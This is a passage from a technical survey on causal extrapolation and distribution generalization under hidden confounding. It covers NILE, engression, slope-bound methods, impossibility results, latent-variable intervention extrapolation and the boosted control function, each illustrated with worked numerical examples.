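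Recent systems still have this problem. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) tested models on tasks whose parameters lay far outside the training range. Standard models made very large errors on these tasks. A method that covered the same distance in three or four small steps did better, but it also became less accurate as the distance grew.

### Function classes that the support determines

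The proof of Proposition 4.7 relies on changing f outside the training support without changing it inside. Proposition 4.4 rules this out by assuming that any two functions in the class that agree on the training support agree everywhere. If f is also identified on the support, then distribution generalization holds for every well-behaved set of interventions, even if the test distribution is arbitrarily far from the training distribution.

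**Finite bases.** One such class consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions that are linearly independent on the support. For instance, if f is quadratic in the dose, its values at three different doses determine it everywhere. Linear models are the special case in which the basis functions are the inputs themselves. If the support spans the input space, the values of a linear f on the support determine it everywhere, so the only remaining difficulty is to identify those values despite the confounding.

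The choice of basis can greatly affect predictions outside the training support. On the interval from 0 to 1, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by at most 0.01, so a realistic sample could hardly distinguish them. At x = 5, they are −0.96 and −15.83. Multiples of sin x form one valid class, and linear combinations of x and x³ form another. Fitting either class would give a unique answer, but the two answers would be far apart at x = 5.

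**Linear extrapolation.** Another class contains all differentiable functions that continue outside the support in a straight line from the nearest support point, with the slope they have at that point. Inside the support, they can have any smooth shape. If f equals 20 and has slope 1.5 at the highest training dose of 10, it must equal 23 at a dose of 12.

**Additive functions.** With several inputs, a test case can lie outside the support although each of its inputs has a familiar value. Suppose two drugs each have a low and a high dose, and no training patient received high doses of both. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, cite Dong and Ma's *First steps toward understanding the extrapolation of nonlinear models to unseen domains* (2022) as a work that assumes additive functions, such as f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). Here this assumption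 is enough, because it implies

$$f(\text{high},\text{high}) = f(\text{high},\text{low}) + f(\text{low},\text{high}) - f(\text{low},\text{low}) .$$

The functions f₁ and f₂ can have any shape. But the assumption fails if the drugs interact, and it does not help with a dose higher than any in training. The two doses must also vary separately in training. If every patient received equal doses of the two drugs, one could add any function to f₁ and subtract it from f₂ without changing the fit to the training data, so the data would not determine the prediction for unequal doses.

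### NILE

Christiansen and colleagues turn the linear extrapolation assumption into a method called NILE, for nonlinear intervention-robust linear extrapolator. It handles one input X and one exogenous variable Z. NILE represents f between the smallest and largest training input as a sum of splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, and extends it in a straight line on both sides. With r for the vector of residuals Y − f(X) in the sample, it minimises

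$$\|r\|^2 + \lambda\,\|P r\|^2 + \tau \int f''(x)^2\,dx .$$

P smooths the residuals as a function of Z. Apart from this smoothing, the first two terms are the anchor regression objective with γ = 1 + λ, applied to splines instead of the raw inputs. The third term penalises curvature.

NILE chooses λ by testing whether the residuals still depend on Z and taking the smallest λ at which the test no longer rejects at the 5% level. It chooses the initial amount of smoothing by cross-validation and increases the curvature penalty along with λ. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, if the set of interventions contains a confounding-removing one, the robust risk of an idealised version of NILE converges to the lowest possible value as the sample grows. The proof assumes that f belongs to the spline class with linear extension, that Z moves the inputs in enough different ways to identify all the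 spline coefficients, and that the test inputs have bounded variance.

In their simulations, each data set had 200 observations from

$$X = \alpha_Z Z + \alpha_H H + \alpha_\varepsilon \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = f(X) + 0.3H + 0.2\varepsilon_Y ,$$

with independent noise variables uniform between −1 and 1. The test interventions set X to fixed values up to 2 in absolute value, while about 90% of the training inputs were between −1 and 1. The comparison included NPREGIV, a nonparametric method that also uses Z to deal with confounding, and an ordinary spline regression with linear extrapolation.

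Without confounding, NILE and the ordinary regression gave nearly the same predictions, because the causal function is then also the best training predictor. Stronger confounding made the ordinary regression more biased. NPREGIV was slightly better than NILE inside the training range but much worse outside it. When Z did not influence X, NILE reduced to the ordinary regression, so it avoided the very unstable estimates that weak exogenous variation causes in many other methods.

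These simulations favour NILE, because the true functions were already straight in the outer 10% of the training data. Christiansen and colleagues therefore also added curvature there. With the largest curvature they tried, 4, the function can be 2 units away from the straight line at a distance of 1. This alone adds 4 to the squared error, compared with a noise variance of about 0.04. NILE's worst-case error rose accordingly, but its linear extrapolation still did better than NPREGIV.

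NILE also gave good estimates of f inside the support. On a published benchmark for nonlinear confounded regression, it had a smaller error than four specialised methods, even with only half of the data.

### Functions with a bounded slope

An analyst who is unwilling to assume a particular shape may still know that the outcome cannot change too quickly with the dose. Suppose every function in the class has a slope of at most K in absolute value, and every test input is within δ of the training support. Two functions that agree at the nearest support point can then differ by at most 2δK at the test input. They differ by this much when the test input is δ away and one function rises at slope K while the other falls at slope K.

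Proposition 4.5 uses this to bound the loss from extrapolating wrongly. Assume that f is identified on the support and that the set contains a confounding-removing intervention, so that the best robust risk is Var(ξ). Any predictor in the class that equals f on the support then has a robust risk within

$$4\delta^2K^2 + 4\delta K\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}$$

of the best possible, whichever model is true. The first term bounds the squared difference between the predictor and the true causal function, and the second bounds the correlation of that difference with the noise. With a slope of at most 2, a distance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, both terms are 4 and the bound is 8. The predictor's worst-case error is therefore at most 9, while the best possible is 1. If all the interventions remove the confounding, the second term disappears and the bound is 4.

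The proposition covers every extension of f with the allowed slope, including the steepest, so an analyst who chooses a cautious extension can get a smaller bound. With a single input, a predictor that stays flat beyond the edge of the support is never more than δK from the truth, which reduces the bound in the example from 8 to about 3.

When all interventions are confounding-preserving, the minimax predictor can itself differ between models. Proposition 4.6 takes the minimax predictor of one model that fits the training data and bounds its excess risk in any other by

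$$12\delta^2K^2 + 32\delta K\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\xi)} .$$

For the same numbers this bound is 44, which is too large to be useful. Any extension of f with the allowed slope has an error of at most 9 in every model that fits, so it is at most 9 above the optimum. Proposition 4.6 improves on this simple argument only if δK is below about 3.5% of the noise standard deviation, so only for inputs very close to the support. Christiansen and colleagues leave open how sharp their bounds are.

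Chen and Xia limit the slope of the predictor instead of the slope of f. They match training inputs to test inputs by optimal transport, which minimizes the total distance between matched inputs. Their results imply that the error in the new environment exceeds the training error by at most a multiple of the average distance between matched inputs, plus a multiple of the average distance between the outcome distributions at those inputs. For example, with absolute error and a predictor whose slope is at most 2, if matched inputs are 0.5 apart on average and their outcome distributions are 1 apart, the error increases by at most 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. Both distances are well defined when the supports differ, and analysts can estimate them from samples. But the estimate requires outcomes from the new environment, so it helps them diagnose a shift rather than choose a predictor in advance.

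### Slopes no more extreme than in training

Pfister and Bühlmann estimate the limits from the training data instead of asking the analyst for K. They assume that, in every direction, the function's slope outside the support stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it. This gives an upper and a lower bound on the function at every new input.

Suppose again that training doses range from 0 to 10 and that f equals 20 at a dose of 10. If the slope varies between 1 and 3 in training, f must be between 22 and 26 at a dose of 12. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint of the two bounds, here 24, is worst-case optimal. It is at most 2 units from the true value, so extrapolation adds at most 4 to the squared error of an ideal prediction. An analyst who knew only that the slope is at most 3 in absolute value could only place f between 14 and 26, and predicting the midpoint, 20, could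 add 36 to the squared error.

For a linear function, the smallest and largest slopes are equal, so the bounds coincide and the function is identified everywhere. The bounds can also coincide far from the data if f does not change in the direction of the new input, so the distance to the nearest training case is a poor measure of a prediction's risk. Pfister and Bühlmann suggest dividing the gap between the bounds by the standard deviation of the noise, and advise caution when the result exceeds 1. In the dosing example, with a noise standard deviation of 2, this happens for doses above 11.

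The assumption can also apply to higher derivatives, for example by limiting the curvature, and the method can start from any standard estimate of the function inside the support. In one example, a straight line fitted nonlinear data well but was misleading outside the training range. Intervals based on a random forest and the extrapolation bounds widened there and still covered the true function.

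The bounds apply to whichever function the analyst supplies. Under hidden confounding, the conditional mean of Y given X can differ in a new hospital, so the analyst must first identify the causal function on the support and then apply the bounds to it.

### Noise that enters before the function

Engression, the method of Shen and Meinshausen, obtains information about f outside the support from the noise. In the models so far, noise is added to f(X), so every outcome reflects a value of f at an observed input. Shen and Meinshausen instead consider

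$$Y = f(X+U) ,$$

where the noise U is independent of X. This could describe patients who absorb more or less of a drug than their prescribed dose. If the highest dose is 10 and some patients absorb 11, their outcomes reveal f at 11.

Using this information requires modeling the whole distribution of Y given X, because the mean alone does not separate the function from the noise. Engression trains a neural network to simulate outcomes from X and random numbers. The loss is the average distance between simulated and real outcomes, minus half the average distance between two simulated outcomes for the same X. It is smallest when the simulated distribution equals the true one.

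Shen and Meinshausen study noise that is added to the input before f is applied. They prove that if this noise is symmetric and never exceeds u_max, and f is nonlinear, strictly monotone and twice differentiable, then engression identifies f up to a distance of u_max beyond the highest training input. A larger u_max therefore allows extrapolation further out, and with unbounded noise engression identifies f everywhere. If the noise is instead added to the output of f, monotonicity does not help, and functions that agree on the training support can differ by any amount at any distance outside it.

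The result is strongest for the median of Y, which is identified up to the same distance u_max. The mean, which minimises squared error, also depends on patients with unusually large U, so there is some uncertainty immediately outside the support, though it grows slowly at first. If the slope is at most 2 and U is uniform between −1 and 1, two models that fit the training data have means that differ by at most 0.125 at a distance of 0.5. For least squares with the same limit on the slope, the maximum difference is 1.

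If the noise is added after the function, engression can be wrong, but its errors are more predictable than those of flexible regression. Shen and Meinshausen analyse the case where f is quadratic and the training data contain only two doses. Engression then converges to the straight line through the average outcomes at those doses. For f(x) = x + x² and doses 2 and 3, this line is 6x − 6, which gives 24 at a dose of 5, where the true value is 30. Fitting a quadratic by least squares has infinitely many solutions here, and its error at any dose other than the two in the training data can be arbitrarily large.

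In an air quality data set, Shen and Meinshausen predicted one pollutant from another after training only on the lowest quarter of the input values. Engression's predictions were accurate for some distance beyond this range and then gradually diverged. Networks of the same architecture trained by least squares gave widely scattered predictions as soon as the inputs left the range.

The independence of U and X rules out hidden confounding. In the single-hospital example from the first section, Y given X is normal with mean 2X and constant variance, which fits Y = 2(X + U) exactly. Engression would return a slope of 2 even if the causal slope is 1. It would extrapolate correctly to patients with higher doses under the same prescribing policy, but not to a hospital that shifts the doses.

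### Which assumptions the training data can test

Any continuous extension of f beyond the training support fits the training data equally well, so the data can contradict an assumption about f only if that assumption has consequences inside the support.

| Assumption | What training data could contradict it | What they cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| f is a sum of given basis functions | No such sum fits inside the support | Whether the formula holds further out |
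| f continues in a straight line | Nothing | The whole assumption |
| The slope is at most K | A steeper slope inside the support | Slopes outside it |
| Slopes stay within the training range | Nothing, if f is smooth | The whole assumption |
| f is additive | Interactions among observed combinations | Interactions in new combinations |
| Noise enters before a monotone function | Quantile curves of the wrong shape | Whether the noise is independent of hidden causes |

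The test in the last row works because, if Y = f(X + U) with f increasing, each quantile of Y given X = x is f(x + u) for a fixed number u. The quantile curves are then horizontally shifted copies of each other. If the average of Y curves upwards in x while its spread remains constant, the analyst can reject the model.

An analyst can also test an extrapolation rule by fitting the model without the patients who received the highest doses and then predicting their outcomes, as in the air quality experiment. This can expose a poor rule, but accurate predictions between doses 8 and 10 do not guarantee accurate predictions at 12, because a drug could become toxic at 11. If there is hidden confounding, accurate predictions for the held-out patients are also weak evidence that the model will predict well at a hospital with a different prescribing policy.

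Identifying f on the support also requires assumptions about how Z and the hidden causes enter the model. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, stresses that one can never infer causal effects from observational data without some assumptions that the data cannot refute. Whether future interventions will be well-behaved also depends on environments the analyst has not yet seen. Christiansen and colleagues leave to future work the search for empirical tests of whether an intervention removes or preserves confounding.

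## Test interventions whose effect the training data do not reveal

Even if the training data determine the causal function at every possible test input, they may leave the minimax predictor open. Under hidden confounding, the best predictor also treats the inputs as signs of the hidden causes, and how informative those signs are depends on the intervention. In a linear model with one input, the slope with the smallest squared error under an intervention i is

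$$b_i = \beta^* + \frac{E_i[X\xi]}{E_i[X^2]} .$$

An analyst may know β* exactly and still not know the fraction. Christiansen and colleagues prove two such impossibility theorems, one for an intervention that ties the input to a hidden cause and one for an intervention that sets an exogenous variable to values that never occurred in training.

### Inputs that follow a hidden cause

Proposition 4.2 uses the model

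$$H = \sigma\varepsilon_H, \qquad X = \gamma Z + \varepsilon_X + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}H, \qquad Y = \beta^* X + \varepsilon_Y + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}H ,$$

where Z and the three ε terms are independent with mean zero. We also give them variance 1. H could be the severity of a patient's illness on some scale that the training records do not include, and σ is its standard deviation on that scale.

Both equations divide H by σ, so σ cancels and only ε_H enters the training data. Models with different values of σ therefore produce the same training distribution. That distribution determines β* if γ is not zero, because β* equals the covariance of Z and Y divided by the covariance of Z and X. With normal noise, the training inputs also cover the whole line, so neither the support nor the causal function causes any difficulty.

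Now suppose that a new hospital has a test that measures severity directly, and its doctors set the dose to X = iH, or i units of the drug per point of severity. Then X = iσε_H, and a predictor with slope b has the residual

$$Y - bX = \big(1-(b-\beta^*)\,i\sigma\big)\varepsilon_H + \varepsilon_Y .$$

Its expected squared error is (1 − (b − β*)iσ)² + 1, which is smallest at b = β* + 1/(iσ). When σ is small, an extra unit of dose indicates a much sicker patient. As σ grows, doses vary more widely and an extra unit indicates a smaller difference in sickness, so the best slope moves closer to the causal slope, β*. The table gives the errors for i = 1.

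| Slope | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| β* + 0.1 | 1.98 | 1.81 | 1 |
| β* + 1 | 1.81 | 1 | 82 |
| β* + 10 | 1 | 82 | 9,802 |

The lowest possible error is 1 in all three models, but the slope that achieves it differs between them. For any slope other than β*, varying σ can make the error arbitrarily large.

The theorem allows i to range over any closed and bounded set of positive numbers. If i ranges from l to u, the minimax slope is β* + 2/(σ(l + u)), with a robust risk of 1 + ((u − l)/(u + l))². For i between 1 and 3, this risk is 1.25, compared with 2 for the causal slope. The two risks become equal as l approaches zero or u grows without limit, and the causal slope then becomes minimax. This agrees with the conditions in the first section, because setting i = 0 gives every patient the same dose, which removes the confounding, and an unlimited i makes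 the dose vary without limit.

These interventions are not well-behaved in the sense of the previous section, because H sets the dose directly instead of acting through the input noise η, which here is ε_X + H/σ. We can predict from the data what happens if a hospital responds more strongly to η, but not what happens if it responds to H itself.

### Exogenous variables set to new values

Proposition 4.9 concerns interventions that set Z to a fixed value. The causal function is linear, but the map g from Z to the inputs may be any continuous function. Christiansen and colleagues prove that distribution generalization fails if there is hidden confounding and the possible test values of Z form a bounded set that includes a region outside the training support.

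We can see why in the dosing example from the first section, where the causal slope is 1, the input noise has variance 2, its covariance with the outcome noise is 2, and the outcome noise has variance 5. Let Z be a score for how strongly a hospital's guidelines favour the drug. In training, Z lies between −1 and 1 and shifts the average dose by exactly Z units, so g(z) = z. New hospitals may have scores of up to 2. The training data are compatible with any continuous g that has the right values between −1 and 1:

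| Behaviour of g between 1 and 2 | Largest shift in dose | Minimax slope | Its robust risk | Robust risk of slope 1.33 | Robust risk of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4 | 5 |
| Continues in a straight line | 2 | 1.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5 |
| Rises steeply to 10 | 10 | 1.02 | 4.96 | 15 | 5 |

Here the numerator in the formula for b_i is known, because setting Z does not change the dependence between the two noise terms, but the denominator contains g(z)², which is unknown. A steep enough g makes the error of any slope other than 1 arbitrarily large.

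The causal slope is not minimax for any of these functions. In the proof, a small step away from the causal coefficients, in the direction of the covariance between input noise and outcome noise, lowers the error at the same initial rate for every value of Z. Because the shifts are bounded, a small enough step lowers the error for all of them. Without confounding, this covariance is zero and the causal function is minimax for every g, so it can be chosen without knowing the size of the shift.

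The earlier results for linear models avoided this problem because the analyst specified the size of the input shifts directly, through M_test. Here the analyst specifies values of Z, and translating them into input shifts requires g. Anchor regression assumes that g is linear, and Christiansen and colleagues use Proposition 4.9 to argue that the method can be extended to nonlinear g only under strong assumptions.

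If Z is a hospital label, even continuity gives no information about a new hospital, because no label is between or near the others. The new hospital may shift the inputs by any amount, possibly outside the training support. If f is also nonlinear and otherwise unrestricted, Proposition 4.7 rules out generalization. Christiansen and colleagues note that this result complements known impossibility results for prediction in an unseen environment.

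The problem is much easier if the new patients come from one of the training hospitals, even if the analyst does not know which. Z is exogenous, so setting it to a training hospital's label reproduces the distribution already observed there. The analyst can therefore compute any predictor's error at each hospital and choose the predictor whose largest error is smallest, without identifying f.

### Bounded error without optimality

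In each table, the causal slope has the same error in every column or row, 2 in one and 5 in the other. An analyst who has identified f can therefore use it and know the error in advance without knowing σ or g. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which rule out a predictor that comes arbitrarily close to the best robust risk in every model that fits the training data.

In the severity example with i = 1, the causal slope's error is always 1 above the optimum. In the guideline example, it is at most 1.33 above, and reaches that when g levels off. Distribution generalization, as formally defined, therefore fails for ε below 1 and 1.33 respectively, but the causal slope satisfies the inequality for larger ε. In general, the causal function's error exceeds the optimum by at most the variance of the outcome noise, because its error equals that variance and no error is negative.

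Proposition 4.7 is a stronger negative result, because there every predictor can be arbitrarily far above the optimum, while here only the non-causal predictors can. If we rank linear predictors by their worst-case robust risk, as Kostin and colleagues propose, the causal slope is the best choice in both examples. Its error can still be well above the optimum, as in the severity example, where it is twice the best possible.

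Knowing the missing quantity even roughly allows a better guarantee. If σ lies between 0.5 and 2, the slope β* + 0.8 has an error of at most 1.36 for i = 1. In the guideline example, suppose a one-unit change in the score changes the average dose by at most two units. Then the shift at a score of 2 is at most 3, and a slope of 1.18 guarantees an error of at most 4.64.

### Knowing how Z moves the inputs

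Proposition 4.8 restores identification for interventions on Z by requiring that all models that fit the training data agree on g at every training and test value of Z. Within the training range, continuity of g is enough, because g(z) is the average input at Z = z. Outside it, g must belong to a class of functions that are determined by their values on the training range, such as the linear functions. The proposition also requires that f is identified on the training support, and that either the test inputs stay inside this support or f extrapolates beyond it.

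In the proof, each intervention on Z is rewritten as an intervention on X. If g is known, setting Z to z is the same as replacing g(Z) with g(z) and leaving η unchanged. Such an intervention on X is always confounding-preserving, so the positive results of the previous section apply. Interventions on Z therefore never cause the difficulty in Proposition 4.2.

If g is linear in the guideline example, the minimax slope of 1.33 improves on the causal slope only if the analyst extrapolates g correctly. Training data cannot rule out a steep rise in the dose instead, so an analyst with little reason to assume g is linear may prefer the causal slope.

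### Linear effects on latent variables

A linear effect of Z on the observed inputs is often implausible, for instance when the inputs are images or dozens of related laboratory values. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, assume instead that Z has a linear effect on a few latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that generate the inputs. With L for the latent variables, their model is

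$$L = \Gamma Z + \eta, \qquad X = m(L), \qquad Y = f(L) + \xi .$$

The matrix Γ and the functions m and f are unknown, and f may be nonlinear. Different values of L always give different values of X. The noise terms η and ξ may depend on each other but not on Z, and η can take any value. The aim is to predict E[f(Γz* + η)], the average outcome after an intervention sets Z to a new value z*.

A regression of Y on Z cannot provide this average. Saengkyongam and colleagues construct two models in which Z lies between 0 and 1 in training and the average outcome is 1/6 at every value in that range. For Z between −3 and −2, the average is 1/6 in one model and 1/12 in the other.

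The variation between patients with the same Z supplies the missing information. If L were observed, the analyst could proceed in three steps:

1. Regress L on Z to estimate Γ, and compute η = L − ΓZ for every patient.
2. Regress Y on L and η with an additive model. Since E[Y | L, η] = f(L) + E[ξ | η], this separates the causal function from the confounding.
3. For a new value z*, add Γz* to every patient's η and average f over the results.

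Econometricians call this the control function approach. It can extrapolate in Z because η already gives L every possible value in training, so f is never needed outside the support of L. In a finite sample, the values of L that are common after an intervention may still be rare. Suppose L = Z + η, with Z uniform between −1 and 1 and η standard normal. If an intervention sets Z to 3, half of the new patients have L above 3, compared with about 0.4% of the training patients.

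The same regression gives a predictor for individual patients. In an environment with Z = z*, the smallest squared error belongs to

$$E[Y \mid X,\, Z = z^*] = f(L) + \lambda(L - \Gamma z^*), \qquad \lambda(v) = E[\xi \mid \eta = v] .$$

In the dosing example, where the input is L itself, this is the conditional mean from the first section, 2x − z*. An analyst who knows z* can therefore correct for the shift without giving up the information about severity.

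### Learning the latent variables

Since L is not observed, the analyst has to learn an encoder φ, a function that computes a representation φ(X) from the inputs. Theorem 4 of Saengkyongam and colleagues shows that the three steps still work if φ(X) equals L up to an invertible affine transformation, meaning multiplication by an invertible matrix plus a constant. Z still affects such a representation linearly, and the regression in the second step accounts for the transformation when estimating f. A representation that distorts L nonlinearly would not work, because a straight-line extrapolation in Z would be wrong.

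*Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) similarly shows that, in a fully linear model, an analyst can find interventions that improve the outcome without identifying the original latent variables. This is possible because a change of coordinates in the latent space also changes the latent variables' coefficients, and the two changes cancel out.

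Theorem 6 gives two properties that can be used to find a suitable encoder φ. The encoder must be invertible on the inputs that can occur, and the average of φ(X) given Z must be linear in Z. Under some regularity conditions, an encoder has both properties exactly when φ(X) is an affine transformation of L. The conditions include a smooth density for η, such as a normal density, and values of Z that fill some open region. Z must also have at least as many components as L.

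The proof uses the function h(L) = φ(m(L)). If the average of h(Γz + η) is linear in z, then the average of its derivative is the same for every training value of z. Because the density of η is analytic, this extends to all values of z. The regularity conditions also ensure that a derivative whose average over η is the same for every z must itself be constant, so h is affine.

The method trains an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses the inputs and the other reconstructs them, and adds a penalty when the average representation is not linear in Z. In simulations with ten inputs, two or four latent variables and 1,000 observations, the learned representation came close to an affine transformation of the true latent variables when Z had a strong enough effect. Autoencoders without the penalty did much worse.

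Saengkyongam and colleagues then simulated 10,000 observations with f(L) = −2L + 10 sin L and predicted average outcomes. A neural network that regressed Y on Z failed outside the training range. Their method improved as the training range widened and was almost perfect when Z ranged from −1.2 to 1.2. In another simulation, with up to ten latent variables, every component of Z was between −1 and 1 in training and between −3 and −1 at test time. The method had a much lower error than the network and did about as well as a version that used the true latent variables. Stronger confounding hardly affected the method, and it still worked with moderate noise in the inputs, although the theorem assumes there is none.

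In all these simulations Z had a linear effect, as the method assumes, so they show that the method can estimate the model but not that real interventions follow it. The assumption is somewhat less restrictive than it looks. If L is a nonlinear but invertible function of other variables on which Z acts linearly, an analyst can treat those variables as the latent ones. If the form of Z's effect is known, the analyst can also transform Z first so that its effect is linear.

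Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest looking for violations of the assumption by comparing ordinary cross-validation with a version that holds out a whole range of Z. This comparison can expose a violation but cannot confirm the assumption, as was also true of holding out the highest doses in the previous section.

### Discrete interventions and unseen categories

The requirement that Z fill an open region excludes hospital labels and other discrete interventions. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for the related problem of predicting the distribution of the measurements X after a new combination of gene perturbations. The vector a records which genes an experiment perturbs, and the experiment shifts the latent variables by Wa, where W is an unknown matrix.

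If the unperturbed latent variables are Gaussian with a known dimension, X is a smooth invertible function of them, and the training shifts span the latent space, then the data determine the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. The data also determine the distribution of X for every new intervention label a whose difference from the reference label is a linear combination of the training labels' differences from it. This requirement resembles the span condition for linear models, but it applies to the intervention labels.

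Identifying the latent variables is therefore not enough to predict the effect of a new label. In an example with two latent variables, perturbing gene 1 shifts them by (1, 0), gene 2 by (0, 1) and gene 3 by (1, 1). Experiments on the first two genes identify the representation and predict the effect of perturbing both together. But they do not reveal the effect of perturbing gene 3, even though its shift is the sum of the other two, because no training label contains gene 3. The same problem arises for a new hospital when Z is a hospital label.

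Descriptions of the categories can connect a new category to those in training. Suppose each gene has a vector of known features, and the latent shift is linear in these features. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example in which the features of gene 3 equal those of gene 1 plus 0.2 times those of gene 2. The model then predicts a unique shift for gene 3, which is (1, 0.2) given the shifts above. This prediction is wrong if the true shift is (1, 1), so the features help only if they reflect what the perturbations do.

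*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general criterion that covers such results. It uses the log-ratio of each intervention, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the latent density under that intervention to the density under a reference intervention. Under the paper's assumptions, two models that agree on all training interventions differ only by a transformation of the latent space that preserves these log-ratios. The models also agree on a new intervention exactly when the same transformation preserves its log-ratio. If a perturbation shifts standard Gaussian latent variables c by w, the log-ratio is wᵀc − ‖w‖²/2. When the shifts of two perturbations add up, the log-ratio of the combination is the sum of their log-ratios plus a constant. A transformation that preserves both log-ratios therefore preserves that of the combination, so training data on the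 two perturbations can determine their combined effect.

An additive outcome model can serve the same purpose without latent shifts. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) proves that, under such a model and with unlimited data, observational records and experiments on one variable at a time identify the effect of setting all the variables together. The result allows hidden confounding.

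Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their approach on about 88,600 leukemia cells under 236 perturbations, 131 of which involved two genes. Training used the unperturbed cells, the single perturbations and a quarter of the double perturbations. Their method did better on the held-out double perturbations than earlier deep learning methods, but only about as well as a linear regression on the original measurements. They suggest noise in the data as a possible reason.

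In a simulation without noise, the method correctly predicted the latent distribution of a new combination, but most of that distribution lay outside the region covered in training. The network that converts latent variables into measurements was trained on few such values, and its predictions were partly wrong. The theorem rules out this error because it assumes unlimited data and Gaussian latent variables, whose support is the whole space.

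## Nonlinear functions with too few shift directions

Most guarantees for nonlinear models so far require the training data to identify the causal function on the training support. This is difficult with many inputs, because the environments usually have to shift the inputs in every direction before an analyst can separate a flexible function from hidden confounding. In linear models, the training data can determine the minimax predictor even when there are fewer shift directions than inputs. Gnecco and colleagues prove a nonlinear counterpart. Their predictor, the boosted control function, can be identified even if the training environments shift the inputs in only one direction.

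The model is

$$X = M_0 Z + V, \qquad Y = f_0(X) + U .$$

Here f_0 is the causal function, V is the input noise, and U is the outcome noise (η and ξ in earlier sections). V and U may depend on each other but not on Z. The rank of the matrix M_0 is the number of directions in which Z can move the inputs, and it may be smaller than the number of inputs.

If Z is a hospital label, k hospitals provide at most k − 1 directions, as in linear models. The model also allows a nonlinear effect of Z if the analyst replaces Z with suitable functions of it. Z can also act directly on the outcome, but only through M_0Z. A direct effect bᵀM_0Z equals bᵀX − bᵀV, so one can add bᵀX to f_0 and subtract bᵀV from U. The new f_0 is no longer causal, but the method still works for prediction.

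### The construction

The first two steps below come from the control function approach in the previous section, and the last two add a correction:

1. Regress X on Z to estimate M_0 and V.
2. Regress Y on X and V with an additive model f(X) + γ(V). The true functions are f_0 and γ_0(V) = E[U | V].
3. Find the combinations of inputs that Z never moves. If the columns of R form a basis of the directions orthogonal to the range of M_0, these combinations are RᵀX. They equal RᵀV, because RᵀM_0 = 0.
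4. Regress γ(V) on RᵀX and add the result to f.

With unlimited data, this gives the boosted control function:

$$f_*(x) = f_0(x) + E[U \mid R^\top X = R^\top x] .$$

Z moves some combinations of the inputs and not others, and both kinds carry information about the hidden causes. The boosted control function uses only the information in the combinations that Z doesn't move. Its residual is U − E[U | RᵀV], which does not contain Z, so it has the same distribution at every hospital, however far Z moves the inputs. The analyst needs Z for training but not for prediction at a new hospital.

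### Two decompositions, one predictor

In an example adapted from Gnecco and colleagues, Z moves the doses of two drugs by the same amount:

$$X_1 = Z + V_1, \qquad X_2 = Z + V_2 .$$

V_1 and V_2 are independent standard normal variables. Suppose that f_0(x) = x_1 and U = V_1 + ε, where ε is independent noise with variance 1. The regression in step 2 cannot find f_0, because

$$E[Y \mid X, V] = X_1 + V_1 = (2X_1 - X_2) + V_2 .$$

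In the first decomposition, the second drug has no effect. In the other, each unit of the second drug lowers the outcome by 1 and each unit of the first raises it by 2. No amount of data of this kind can show which decomposition is correct.

Z never moves the difference X_1 − X_2, which equals V_1 − V_2. Since V_1 and V_2 are independent with equal variance, the best prediction of V_1 from this difference is ½(X_1 − X_2), and the best prediction of V_2 is −½(X_1 − X_2). Step 4 therefore gives

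$$x_1 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2) = 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2, \qquad (2x_1-x_2) - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2) = 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 .$$

Without step 4, the predictor would be robust but possibly very inaccurate. Every function of the form x_1 + c(x_1 − x_2) has a residual that does not contain Z, and its expected squared error is 1 + (1 − c)² + c². This error is 2 for both of the functions above and 182 for c = 10. Its minimum is 1.5, at c = ½.

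Because this example is linear, anchor regression would approach the same coefficients as its penalty grows. The boosted control function extends this limit to nonlinear f_0. If the true function were x_1², for instance, the data would identify it only up to an added function of x_1 − x_2, and step 4 would again resolve the ambiguity.

The guarantee covers only the directions of M_0. Suppose a new hospital raises the first dose alone by t. If f_0 = x_1, the residual of the boosted control function becomes

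$$Y - 1.5X_1 + 0.5X_2 = U - \tfrac12(V_1 - V_2) - \tfrac{t}{2} ,$$

so its predictions are too high by t/2 on average. If f_0 = 2x_1 − x_2, they are too low by t/2. The analyst cannot correct the bias, because the training data do not reveal its sign. The table gives the expected squared errors, with least squares fitted to training data in which Z has variance 1.

| Predictor | Z = 0 | Z = 5 | Z = 0, first dose raised by 4, f_0 = x_1 | Z = 0, first dose raised by 4, f_0 = 2x_1 − x_2 |
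|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 1.67x_1 − 0.33x_2 | 1.22 | 4 | 8.33 | 3 |
| x_1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 2x_1 − x_2 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Boosted control function, 1.5x_1 − 0.5x_2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

An analyst also has to estimate which combinations Z does not move, and can err in either direction. If Z moves a combination only slightly and the analyst treats it as fixed, the predictor will rely on it and may fail at a hospital that moves it further. If sampling error makes a fixed combination appear to move, step 4 leaves it out, and the predictor keeps the arbitrary function of that combination that the additive regression put into f.

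### Conditions for identification

Suppose that some other pair f and γ fits the training data as well as f_0 and γ_0, and let D = f − f_0. Then

$$D(M_0 z + v) = \gamma_0(v) - \gamma(v) .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on z, so D must have the same value for every training value of Z. If this implies that D is constant along all the directions of M_0, then D depends on the inputs only through RᵀX. In that case γ(V) = γ_0(V) − D, and step 4 subtracts exactly the excess D in f. Every decomposition then leads to the same predictor.

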